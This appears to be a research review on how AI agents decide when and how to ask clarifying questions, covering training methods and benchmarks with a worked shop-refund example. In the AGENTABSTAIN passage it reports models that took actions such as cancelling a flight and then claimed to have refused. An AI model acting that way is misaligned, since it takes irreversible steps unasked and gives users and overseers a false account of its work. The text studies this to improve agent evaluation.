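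Missing a condition can be expensive. Suppose ten customers a year want €400 back, and the owner refunds only the three whose item is faulty. The assistant asks, "Do you refund large sums?" If the owner is thinking of faulty items and says yes, the assistant will wrongly refund seven customers, which costs €2,800 a year. If the owner says no, it will wrongly refuse three customers, which costs €60 a year if each wrong refusal costs €20. The answer "Only if it's faulty" takes the owner a few seconds longer to write and avoids both losses.

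A question about one particular customer is easier to answer with a yes or no, because that customer's item either is faulty or isn't. But the assistant still won't know what the answer depended on, and may later apply it to the wrong customers. It should therefore also ask for the reason, or at least invite the owner to add one. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to handle answers like "sometimes". A language model can already do this, so it has little reason to force a yes or no.

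### How much context to include

The owner may also give a wrong answer because the assistant left important information out of its question. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied this problem with robots in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*. Cakmak and Thomaz cite their work on how different kinds of extra information improve the accuracy of teachers' answers.

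Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, studied questions closer to the shop assistant's. People labelled records of their own activities in one study and sorted a stranger's emails into folders in another. Rosenthal and Dey identify five things that agents commonly vary in such questions: the amount and level of context, how uncertain the agent is, what answer it predicts, and whether it asks the person for further feedback.

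In the shop, the amount of context is how much of the customer's history the owner sees. The level could be the original message or a summary such as "large refund, eight days". The assistant could add that it is unsure but would refuse, and ask the owner to give the reason for the decision.

Some of these additions have drawbacks. A summary is quick to read, but it may leave out that the item was marked "final sale". A prediction lets the owner confirm with one word, but a busy owner may confirm a wrong prediction. The assistant could reduce this risk by giving its prediction only when a mistake would do little harm, and asking a neutral question about the €400 instead.

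According to Kruijff and Brenner's *Phrasing Questions* (2009), a robot's question should show what it is about and what kind of answer the robot wants, given what the robot and the person both already know. The owner knows the shop's products but not which two replies the assistant has read, so the assistant needs to mention only the replies.

### Choosing words by what the listener will understand

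An agent can also test its wording before it asks. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues did this in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014) with a team of robots that assembled a small IKEA table. When something went wrong, such as a table leg being out of reach, a robot worked out what a person could do to fix it and then searched for the words to ask.

The robot already had a model for understanding instructions, which scored how well a phrase fitted an object or action in front of it. The simplest way to use this model in reverse is to pick the sentence that best fits the action the robot wants, but this favours vague sentences. Each extra phrase might not fit, so it can lower the score but never raise it. "Give me the white leg" therefore always scores at least as well as a longer description of the same leg.

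Tellex and colleagues therefore had the robot consider everything else the sentence could mean:

chance of being understood = fit with the intended action / total fit with all possible actions

Suppose there are two white legs, one on a black table and one on the floor, and the robot wants the one on the table. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Request | Fit with the leg on the table | Fit with the leg on the floor | Chance of getting the right leg |
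|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

If there were only one white leg, the method would choose the shorter request. It therefore adds detail only where it prevents a misunderstanding. The method resembles the model of a teacher who picks the example that would lead a literal reader to infer the right aim, except that here the learner chooses what to say.

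Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. They showed people a request and a picture of a scene, and asked them to pick the matching action from five videos. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| How the robot chose its words | People who picked the right action |
|---|---|
| Always "Help me" | 21% |
| A template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit with the intended action | 52.3% |
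| Best chance of being understood | 64.3% |
| The researchers wrote the request | 94% |

Choosing a request by how the listener would understand it worked significantly better than the template, while choosing only the best-fitting sentence did not. But the method was still far behind the requests written by the researchers, who had tried out their wording on people beforehand. The robot's small vocabulary was part of the problem. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it, and the robot couldn't say "next to".

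Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task while the robots occasionally asked for help. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard specific requests chosen by the listener model. Help was error-free 57.1% of the time with the vague request and 77.6% of the time with the specific ones. People who heard the specific requests also thought the robots communicated their needs better. Eventual success rates didn't differ significantly, perhaps because people had 60 seconds to try several things. The study is weak evidence for the listener model itself, since a simple template might also have done much better than "Please help me".

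A request can be clear and still ask for something the person finds hard to do. About half of the robots' requests were for a person to hand them a part, which people struggled to do even after practice. Tellex and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the person to put the part on the floor nearby instead. Similarly, a shop owner who never finds time to write a full reply might be happy to answer in one line.

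A language-model agent could adapt the method by giving its request to a second model that sees only what the owner will see. If the second model responds to "Could you send a reply about a large refund?" with a reply about a €90 refund, the agent should state the sum it means. This is an inference from the robot study. However, the second model may understand a request that a busy owner misreads, especially if both models have learned to use words in the same way.

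### Showing what the agent has already learned

Questions also affect what the teacher thinks the agent knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might ask the person to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't. The answer would be informative, but the person would think the robot was still confused about stacking.

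Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to vary what it is unsure about and keep the rest steady. In their model, a question seems less likely the more its features differ from what the robot has learned:

P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−squared difference)

The difference covers both the average of each feature and how much it varies. Suppose the robot's preferred height averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it always puts the dishes exactly on the stack. Two paths at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 that both stack the dishes match this perfectly, so the expression equals 1. If one path instead leaves the dishes 0.6 from the stack, the average and the standard deviation for stacking both become 0.3. The squared difference is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the expression falls to 0.84. After three such questions it is 0.58, so a person who remembers all three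 has more reason to misjudge what the robot knows.

The robot can't simply choose whichever question reveals the most. It might show two paths that both go up and down, which makes clear that it is unsure about height but gives the person no useful choice. Habibian and colleagues therefore add the two aims together:

value of a question = information gain + λ × how strongly the person would believe the truth about what the robot has learned

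The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping the person informed.

In an online survey, 50 people watched questions that the robot had chosen only to reveal what it knew, and they correctly judged which of three features it was unsure about. Ten other people then taught a real robot three tasks by answering eight comparison questions for each. They found that questions chosen both to inform the robot and to reveal what it knew were easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only to inform it. Their views of how well the robot had learned the tasks did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question, but a study of ten people could have missed a difference.

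A second group of ten people taught a robot that the researchers had secretly prevented from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen only for information, people were unsure whether the robot had learned anything, even the things it had learned. After questions that combined both aims, they correctly recognised that it had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to pick up, which is useful to know before letting the robot work alone.

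One drawback is that the robot has less to learn from each new answer as time goes on, so its questions gradually become displays of what it knows. Without a stopping rule, it would keep asking after it no longer needed answers. A text agent can avoid this by stating what it has learned in a sentence. The studies with a real robot didn't include a robot that simply stated what it had learned, so they don't show whether carefully chosen paths work better than a plain statement.

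### Two requests, before and after

A good request therefore has five parts: what the agent already understands, the one point that is still open, the exact case, the form and length of the answer it needs, and permission to say that the point doesn't matter. Here is a poor request from the shop's assistant:

> I'm not sure about refunds. Could you send me another example?

And here is a better one:

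> From your two replies, I understand that you refund small sums in full when customers write within nine days. I don't know whether the sum matters. The customer below wrote eight days after delivery and wants €400 back for a lamp. Would you refund all of it, refund part of it or refuse? One line is enough. If it depends on something else, please tell me what. If the sum makes no difference, please say so.

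The same parts work for a coding task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a download button to a page of orders, "like the one on the customers page". The agent could write:

> Could you clarify the requirements for the download?

The developer thinks the requirements are already clear and may only repeat them. This request is easier to answer:

> The orders download now has the same button, column order and date format as the customers download. I'm only unsure whether the file should follow the filters on the page, because the customers page has none. If someone filters for unpaid orders and sees 12 out of 3,000, should the file contain 12 rows or 3,000? A number is enough, unless it depends on something. If you don't mind either way, I'll include only the 12.

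Each better request opens by stating what the agent considers settled, which Habibian's robot shows by keeping settled features steady. The developer can see that the date format is no longer in doubt, and can object if the agent has misunderstood it. The next sentence names the open point, as Merker's robot did with the laptop.

The idea of naming the exact case comes from work by Tellex and colleagues. "Another example" could mean a third small refund or a large one, but only one customer fits the description in the better request. Offering a choice between 12 rows and 3,000 has the same purpose, because the two readings of the developer's instruction give different numbers.

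The request lists possible answers because, with the laptop, people knew which feature the robot was referring to but not what they were supposed to show it. The request also invites people to add a condition because there were hidden conditions in Cakmak and Thomaz's second experiment. This invitation is especially useful in the refund request, where the owner may be thinking about whether the lamp is faulty.

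Permission to say that the point doesn't matter has the least evidence supporting it. Merker and colleagues told all their participants that the robot should keep away from electronics, so nobody in the study had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop. There is still a reason to include this permission, because a request to focus on something implies that it matters, and an indifferent teacher may invent a preference to be helpful. The coding request makes indifference easy to express by saying what the agent will do if the teacher has no preference.

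Applying these findings to text is mostly inference. Apart from Rosenthal and Dey's work on activity records and emails, the evidence comes from people who moved a robot arm, watched its paths, handed it parts or answered it aloud. A shop owner can reread a message, answer at length and ask what the assistant meant, so a vague request is probably less harmful than it was with the furniture robots, which couldn't answer the clarifying questions some helpers asked.

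None of these studies tested all five parts together, and a longer request takes longer to read. The better refund request is about 80 words and takes roughly 20 seconds to read, which is reasonable when a mistake could cost €400. For a €20 refund, the assistant could leave out whatever the owner is unlikely to misunderstand and ask, "This customer wrote after 90 days. Would you still refund the €20?"

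## Training agents to ask

Language models rarely ask questions unless someone prompts or trains them to. Several research groups have tried to change this, and their results show that teaching a model to ask useful questions is easier than teaching it when to ask.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* compared how often models recognise that a question is ambiguous with how often they ask about it. Ten models received 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models answered every question as usual and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model checked which answers from the first test contained a clarifying question.

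Nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when they were simply answering, none of the ten asked for clarification on more than 5% of these questions. They asked even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

But the models didn't know as much as the title suggests. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Averaging accuracy on the two kinds of question gives 62% for the best model and 51% for the worst, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the labels may be wrong, because Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, found that some of the interpretations listed in the same dataset were implausible. Even so, an agent that acted on these judgements would ask many needless questions, so training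 has to improve the agent's judgement as well as its willingness to ask. The models in the study are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### How rewarding single replies teaches guessing

Developers commonly train models on rankings by people who see the conversation so far and choose the better next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this favours guessing over asking, because a complete answer looks more helpful than a question and the raters don't see what the question would have led to.

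Suppose the shop's assistant thinks the owner is equally likely to approve or refuse a customer's request for a €400 refund. A rater gives 8 points to the reply the owner wanted, 4 points to the opposite reply and 5 points to a question, because it doesn't yet help the customer. Guessing earns 6 points on average, so it beats asking. If the rater instead scores the reply the assistant sends after the owner has answered, that reply is right every time and earns 8 points. Even if the rater takes off a point for the delay, asking beats guessing by 7 points to 6.

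Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but an example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) fits it. A user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked what the user needed. A model that rated each reply's helpfulness scored the code higher. When the rating included the next few turns, the question scored much higher, because it led to code that worked. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier research in which training on human preferences was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

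### Copying questions that helped

The simplest remedy is to let a model ask many questions, keep the ones that helped and train the model to imitate them. STaR-GATE does this with simulated people:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and a description of an invented person, and writes the ideal reply for that person.
2. The model in training sees only the request. It asks up to three questions of another model, which plays the person. This happens ten times, giving ten conversations.
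3. The method keeps the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable, as measured by the original model.
4. The original model trains on the questions from that conversation and on a final reply that uses the answers. The improved model then produces the conversations for the next round.

The study used 500 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, for training and 50 others for testing. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's in 72% of comparisons. The figure fell to between 62% and 65% when less capable models played the person.

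Better questions seem to explain only a small part of this. Andukuri and colleagues also had the original model write replies from the trained model's conversations. These replies won at most 57% of comparisons, and only half after a third round. The trained model had mainly become better at using the answers.

In one variation, a model trained only on the questions lost the ability to reply and kept asking. In another, a model trained on GPT-4's ideal replies began to invent personal details, because those replies used facts that had never come up in the conversation. If the shop's assistant were trained on replies by someone who knows all the owner's rules, it might likewise learn to state rules that the owner never told it.

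STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because every training conversation contains at least one question.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues compare clarifying questions with direct answers as well as with each other. They start from trivia questions to which different annotators gave different answers, and treat each answer as the one a different user wants. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users respond to each clarifying question, and the model then gives each user an answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

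Suppose four people ask about "football", and two of them mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies two people, while asking which sport they mean can satisfy all four. A question that doesn't reveal which sport they mean still satisfies only two. Training favors the response that satisfies more people, or the direct answer if there is a tie, so the model learns to ask only when a question would satisfy more people than a guess.

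The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models that always asked one question:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also using ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Also using results one turn later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead helped all three models. It even helped with questions that had only one reading. One possible reason is that the simulated users knew the right answer and gave hints. Zhang and colleagues threw out responses that contained the answer, but a response can narrow the possibilities without containing it.

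Deciding when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it did so about 56% of the time. Its choices agreed with the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from random choices at the same rate. The model was somewhat better at predicting when its direct answer would be right.

Wu and colleagues look further ahead. They score an entire conversation as

reward = task success − penalty for length + interactivity

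where a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and the length penalty can't exceed 1. To score a reply, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue and average the rewards. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing cost.

After this training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 16.5% of the maths problems, up from 11.0%, and its code passed 13.0% of the tests, up from 9.3%. Prompting the original model to ask questions gave 12.5% and 11.0%. The trained model was also rated much more interactive, but this is less impressive because the training rewarded interactivity.

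The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with the original model, the prompted model or the trained model. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and took 10.4% less time. Those who used the prompted model took about 6% longer than those who used the original (calculated from the published time savings), and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

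The trained model still asked too often. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

### Rewarding the information in the answer

These methods mostly reward the result, which may depend on many things besides the question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward the question for what the model learns from the answer:

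reward = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability of the true goal before it

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a written description of what the user wants. Deng and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the words and word fragments in that description, so that long goals don't count for more. If the user's answer raises the typical probability per fragment from 0.40 to 0.48, the reward for asking is ln(0.48/0.40) = 0.18. An answer that makes the true goal seem less likely gives a negative reward, and not asking gives exactly zero. The method therefore doesn't need a separate penalty for useless questions, but it doesn't account for the user's effort.

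This reward differs from the information gain used to choose questions because it is calculated after an answer is received and requires the true goal, which is available during training but not once the agent is deployed.

If the simulated user explained everything when the model asked "Can you tell me more?", the model would get a high reward for a vague question. Deng and colleagues therefore had the simulated user reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

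They trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent at work and decide after each step whether to ask the user something. It trained only on shop tasks. The researchers then tested it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks:

| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model, 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 |
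| Trained model, 1.7 billion parameters | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained model helped all five agents, while the larger untrained one helped some and hindered others. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. The skill carried over to a new setting, which is encouraging, but with 50 tasks, one more success raises an agent's score by two percentage points.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. With one of the agents, this worked just as well on the shopping tasks, but on the airline tasks success fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without any questions.

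Leaving out the "before" part of the reward also lowered success. This is puzzling, because the training compares several questions in the same situation, and subtracting the same number from each score shouldn't change which question is best. Part of the difference may be chance.

### Rewarding questions about missing details

Another approach is to remove details from a complete request and reward the model for asking about them. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, did this with exam questions, mainly in mathematics and medicine. A patient's age might disappear from a medical question, for example. A judge model, which has the list of missing details, scores each turn:

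| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about all the missing details | +1.0 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| On the last turn, answers correctly | +1.0 |
| On the last turn, answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| On the last turn, is still asking | −2.0 |

A model can learn bad habits from these rewards. If they add up over a conversation, a model that asks about half the details at a time earns 1.6 before it answers, while one that asks about all of them at once earns 1.0. The model also gets no bonus for answering a complete request immediately.

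Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of cases in which it obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 21% to 68%. The second result is better evidence that the model learned to ask, because some of the gain in accuracy probably came from learning the subject. Its accuracy also rose from 65% to 94% on complete medical questions, where it had nothing to ask about.

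On a separate set of clear tasks, the share that the model answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published fractions suggest that there were only eight such tasks, so the drop may represent three unnecessary questions. But CollabLLM showed the same tendency. Another version of the model was trained to correct false claims in a request. In 46% of conversations with such claims, it kept asking questions after it had resolved everything.

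In software, missing details differ in importance, and the user may not know them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from 500 real bug reports. In a sample of 700 shortened reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to matter most, followed by missing guidance on how to make the fix, though the ranking is uncertain.

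They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask for useful information that the user can provide. "What URL appears in the error message?" is easy to answer, but few users could answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" The coding agent solved about as many problems with this model's questions as with GPT-5's (36.8%), and the model asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. This is a rough test, because a real user could also run the program again to find the answer.

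### Imitation or trial and error

STaR-GATE trains a model to imitate selected conversations. Most later methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Zhao and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because imitation improved their model's questions but made it worse at unfamiliar tasks, particularly conversations about health.

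But reinforcement learning can do worse when an agent needs several questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compared the two approaches on dialogues in which the model had to work out what an ambiguous description referred to. The table shows how often the model asked the right number of questions and then answered correctly:

| Training | Two questions needed | Three questions needed |
|---|---|---|
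| Imitation | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (ArCHer) | 62.3% | 20.0% |

A likely reason is that a model trained by trial and error has to discover that a second or third question helps, while a model trained by imitation sees complete examples. A developer could start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, as several of these methods do.

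### Setting the price of a question

How much should a question cost the agent? Berant and colleagues make the cost explicit and include it in the model's instructions:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

The model should ask a question if the answer would raise its expected accuracy, measured from 0 to 100, by more than α points. Otherwise, it can guess or, if β is low, give an answer for each likely meaning. A single model can therefore serve both a patient shop owner and a busy one.

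Training must avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and α is 20. A guess scores 100 or 0, for an average of 50, while asking scores 80 every time. Keeping the highest-scoring conversation would mean keeping a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues therefore average the scores over the possible meanings, choose the best course of action, and then pick a conversation to imitate.

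On ambiguous and clear trivia questions together, the trained model asked for clarification 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when α was 2 and 18% when α was 20. It also behaved sensibly at penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties in its prompt but had no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, but it adjusted less than the trained model did.

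An agent that can also request demonstrations needs a cost that depends on the effort it asks for. One way to combine the ideas so far is

reward = task success + w × information gained − c × effort

where success is 1 or 0 and information is in bits. The weight w sets the value of a bit, and c is the price of a unit of effort. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) similarly adds a reward for information to the reward for the result, and gives both the same weight. The bonus for information is useful because an answer may help with later customers, and because it shows the agent which question helped when several came before the final result.

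Suppose that 95 of every 100 customers are routine, and the assistant is 98% sure what the owner would do. With the other five, it is 50% sure. A yes/no question counts as one unit of effort and always leads to the right reply. It gives 0.14 bits for a routine customer and 1 bit for a difficult one. With w = 0.1, the rewards are as follows:

| Price c | Routine: guess | Routine: ask | Difficult: guess | Difficult: ask | Questions per 100 customers | Mistakes per 100 customers |
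|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.4 |

If the penalty for asking a question is too low, the agent asks about everyone, and the owner answers 95 extra questions to prevent about two mistakes. If the penalty is too high, the agent never asks and gets half of the difficult cases wrong. The middle penalty is reasonable when a mistake is about as bad as ten questions. If a mistake could cost €400, success should count for more.

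The value of information can cause the same trouble. If w rises from 0.1 to 1 while c stays at 0.1, asking about a routine customer earns 1.04 and guessing earns 0.98, so the agent again asks about everyone, collecting information for its own sake.

Effort matters when the agent can choose what to request. In the experiment with the robot Simon, a demonstration took people about seven times as long as a yes/no answer. Suppose a written reply to a difficult customer would give the assistant 2 bits of information. At the middle penalty, requesting it earns 1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while the yes/no question earns 1.00. If every request carried the same 0.1 penalty, the written reply would earn 1.10, and the agent would learn to ask the owner for written replies instead.

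### Training agents to request examples

These methods all train language models to ask questions that people answer in words. None of them trains a model to choose between asking a question, requesting a demonstration and showing a draft for correction. Vijayvargiya and colleagues come closest, because the information missing from their bug reports includes error traces and short pieces of code that reproduce the problem, and a request for such code is a request for an example. But their simulated user can only pass on what the original report contained, and the reward doesn't compare kinds of request.

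Robots request demonstrations, but training usually covers only part of the decision about when to ask and what kind of help to ask for. SafeDAgger learns when the teacher should take over but not what kind of help to request, while INQUIRE calculates which kind of request to make rather than learning it. *ACE-CaP-0* shows that a capable language model can use demonstrations it has requested.

The methods above suggest how to train the missing skill:

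1. Choose a task with a known rule, and give the agent a few examples that fit several rules. Hide an example that would decide between them.
2. Let the agent carry on, ask a question, show a draft or request an example of a particular case.
3. Have a simulated teacher respond to exactly what the agent requested. If the agent asks for "another example", it gets a typical one.
4. Test the agent on fresh cases, including some on which the rules disagree.
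5. Reward the share it gets right, minus the cost of the teacher's effort.

The fresh cases are necessary because a demonstration shows the answer to the case it covers, so an agent scored on that case could do well by copying.

Suppose the shop's assistant still considers all four refund rules equally likely. The test covers three new customers: one wants €22 back after eight days, one wants €400 back after eight days, and one wants €20 back after 90 days. A written reply from the owner carries a penalty of 0.1.

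| Request | What the assistant receives | Expected share correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67% | 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67 |
| "Another example" | A third small, prompt refund | 67% | 0.57 |
| A reply to a customer who wants €400 after 90 days | The decision and the reason for it | 100% | 0.90 |

The vague request scores worse than no request, which is the lesson the agent needs to learn.

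Training should also include tasks in which the first examples are sufficient, so that the agent learns to proceed without asking. It should average rewards over all the rules that fit the examples given, as Berant and colleagues do over meanings, because otherwise a lucky guess would look like a good decision. The agent should also practise using what it receives in reply, since this accounted for much of STaR-GATE's improvement.

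Programming by example would be a good place to start, because a computer can find distinguishing inputs and check new outputs automatically. Simulating a realistic teacher would be harder, because the teacher might send the wrong example, make a mistake in a demonstration or ignore a request that takes ten minutes to answer. An agent trained only with a perfect teacher would probably ask for too many demonstrations.

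## Testing whether an agent asks well

An agent can finish a task without having asked well. The shop's assistant might guess that the owner would refund the €400 and happen to be right, or it might ask ten questions where one would do. A test that scores only the finished reply would give both full marks. It needs to measure several things separately:

| What to measure | In the shop |
|---|---|
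| Timing | The assistant asks about the €400 customer but answers the €22 customer without asking |
| Target | It asks about the sum, which changes the reply, and not about the gift wrapping, which doesn't |
| Clarity | The owner understands the question and is able to answer it |
| Cost | The owner spends little time reading, answering and getting back to work |
| Later work | The assistant handles new customers better than before |

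### Asking or acting

An agent that asks about everything never misses a gap, so a test of when it asks must also include tasks where asking is a mistake. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in one respect, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should ask or refuse. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so it scores zero if it always acts or always asks. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

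The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini, but made different mistakes:

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
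| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

A shop owner who worries about unwanted refunds would prefer the second model, while one who hates needless questions would prefer the first.

The models took little account of how serious a mistake would be. When they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of tasks that changed something, such as sending an email, and in 62% of tasks that only reported information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted first and then claimed to have refused. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A tester therefore has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

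Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as equally good, so an assistant that refused to deal with the €400 customer would score as well as one that asked the owner. The models they tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

People's own questions are one possible standard for judging when an agent should ask. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared people and language models in 100 dialogues from a building game, in which one person describes a structure and another builds it from coloured blocks. When a phrase such as "the red end" could mean two things, the builders hardly ever asked which one was meant. They built something and then checked with "like that?" They did ask when an instruction left out part of the task, as in "what color blocks?" The models asked more questions about ambiguous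 phrases and fewer about the task.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt required the models to ask if an instruction was unclear. The models were also small or are now dated, and only one person judged whether their questions were relevant. Still, the builders' behaviour makes sense in a game where blocks are easy to move, although one wrong guess led to a lot of rebuilding. A refund is harder to reverse, so the shop's assistant might learn to guess too often if a test rewarded it for asking only when these builders would have asked.

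### Asking about what matters

An agent may ask at the right time but about the wrong thing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, usually simulated, knows the missing facts.

In one task, the agent plans a morning of rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. The second is a decoy, which Tang and colleagues call a twin.

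A program called a solver, which finds the best plan for a fully described problem, works out how much each fact matters. Every plan has a loss. The loss is 1 if the plan is unworkable, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan is worse than the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is then the loss that an agent risks with the safest plan available if it doesn't know whether the fact holds:

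value of a fact = minimum over all plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

Suppose one route costs €100 but is impossible if the van has to be back by 10:00, and another costs €120 and works either way. Choosing the first risks a loss of 1. Choosing the second loses 0.2 if the van has all morning and nothing if it doesn't, so the value of knowing the return time is 0.2. If the same route is best in both cases, the value is zero.

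A fact can lower the best possible result and still not be worth asking about, if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit but left the best recipe unchanged. The true price of maltose changed the recipe, so it was worth asking about. A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time was worth 0.353 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other missing facts.

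The operator can send up to 15 messages and answers only questions about specific things, so "any other constraints?" gets the agent nowhere. Tang and colleagues score the first plan the agent submits, because a rejection would itself reveal that something was missing. They tested four models:

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Decisive facts learned | Decoys learned |
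|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. They could mostly solve the problems when they had the facts, but they failed to find those facts out themselves. Even the three models that regularly asked questions learned the decisive facts only slightly more often than the decoys. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the decoys.

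After up to two rejected plans, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.45 for the three models that asked regularly. GLM-5.3 Flash almost never asked, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62. Scoring only the final plan would hide most of the difference in how the models asked.

The comparison with decoys is harder to interpret than it looks because the solver's value for each fact is based on the actual answer, which an agent doesn't know when it chooses its question. Vehicle 2's return time doesn't matter if it's 10:40 but might if it's 9:30, so asking about it may have been reasonable. Even an ideal agent would learn some decoys. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank possible questions, but they didn't test such an agent, so we don't know how large the gap between 52% and 41% should have been. The number of unworkable plans is stronger evidence because it doesn't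 depend on the decoys. It may still overstate the problem for a shop, where the owner would probably answer "Is there anything else I should know?" Each model also attempted each task only once.

### Asking before writing software

Missing facts cause similar trouble in programming. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client unlimited questions. It then writes the software without further help, and passes only if the software meets every requirement in the tests.

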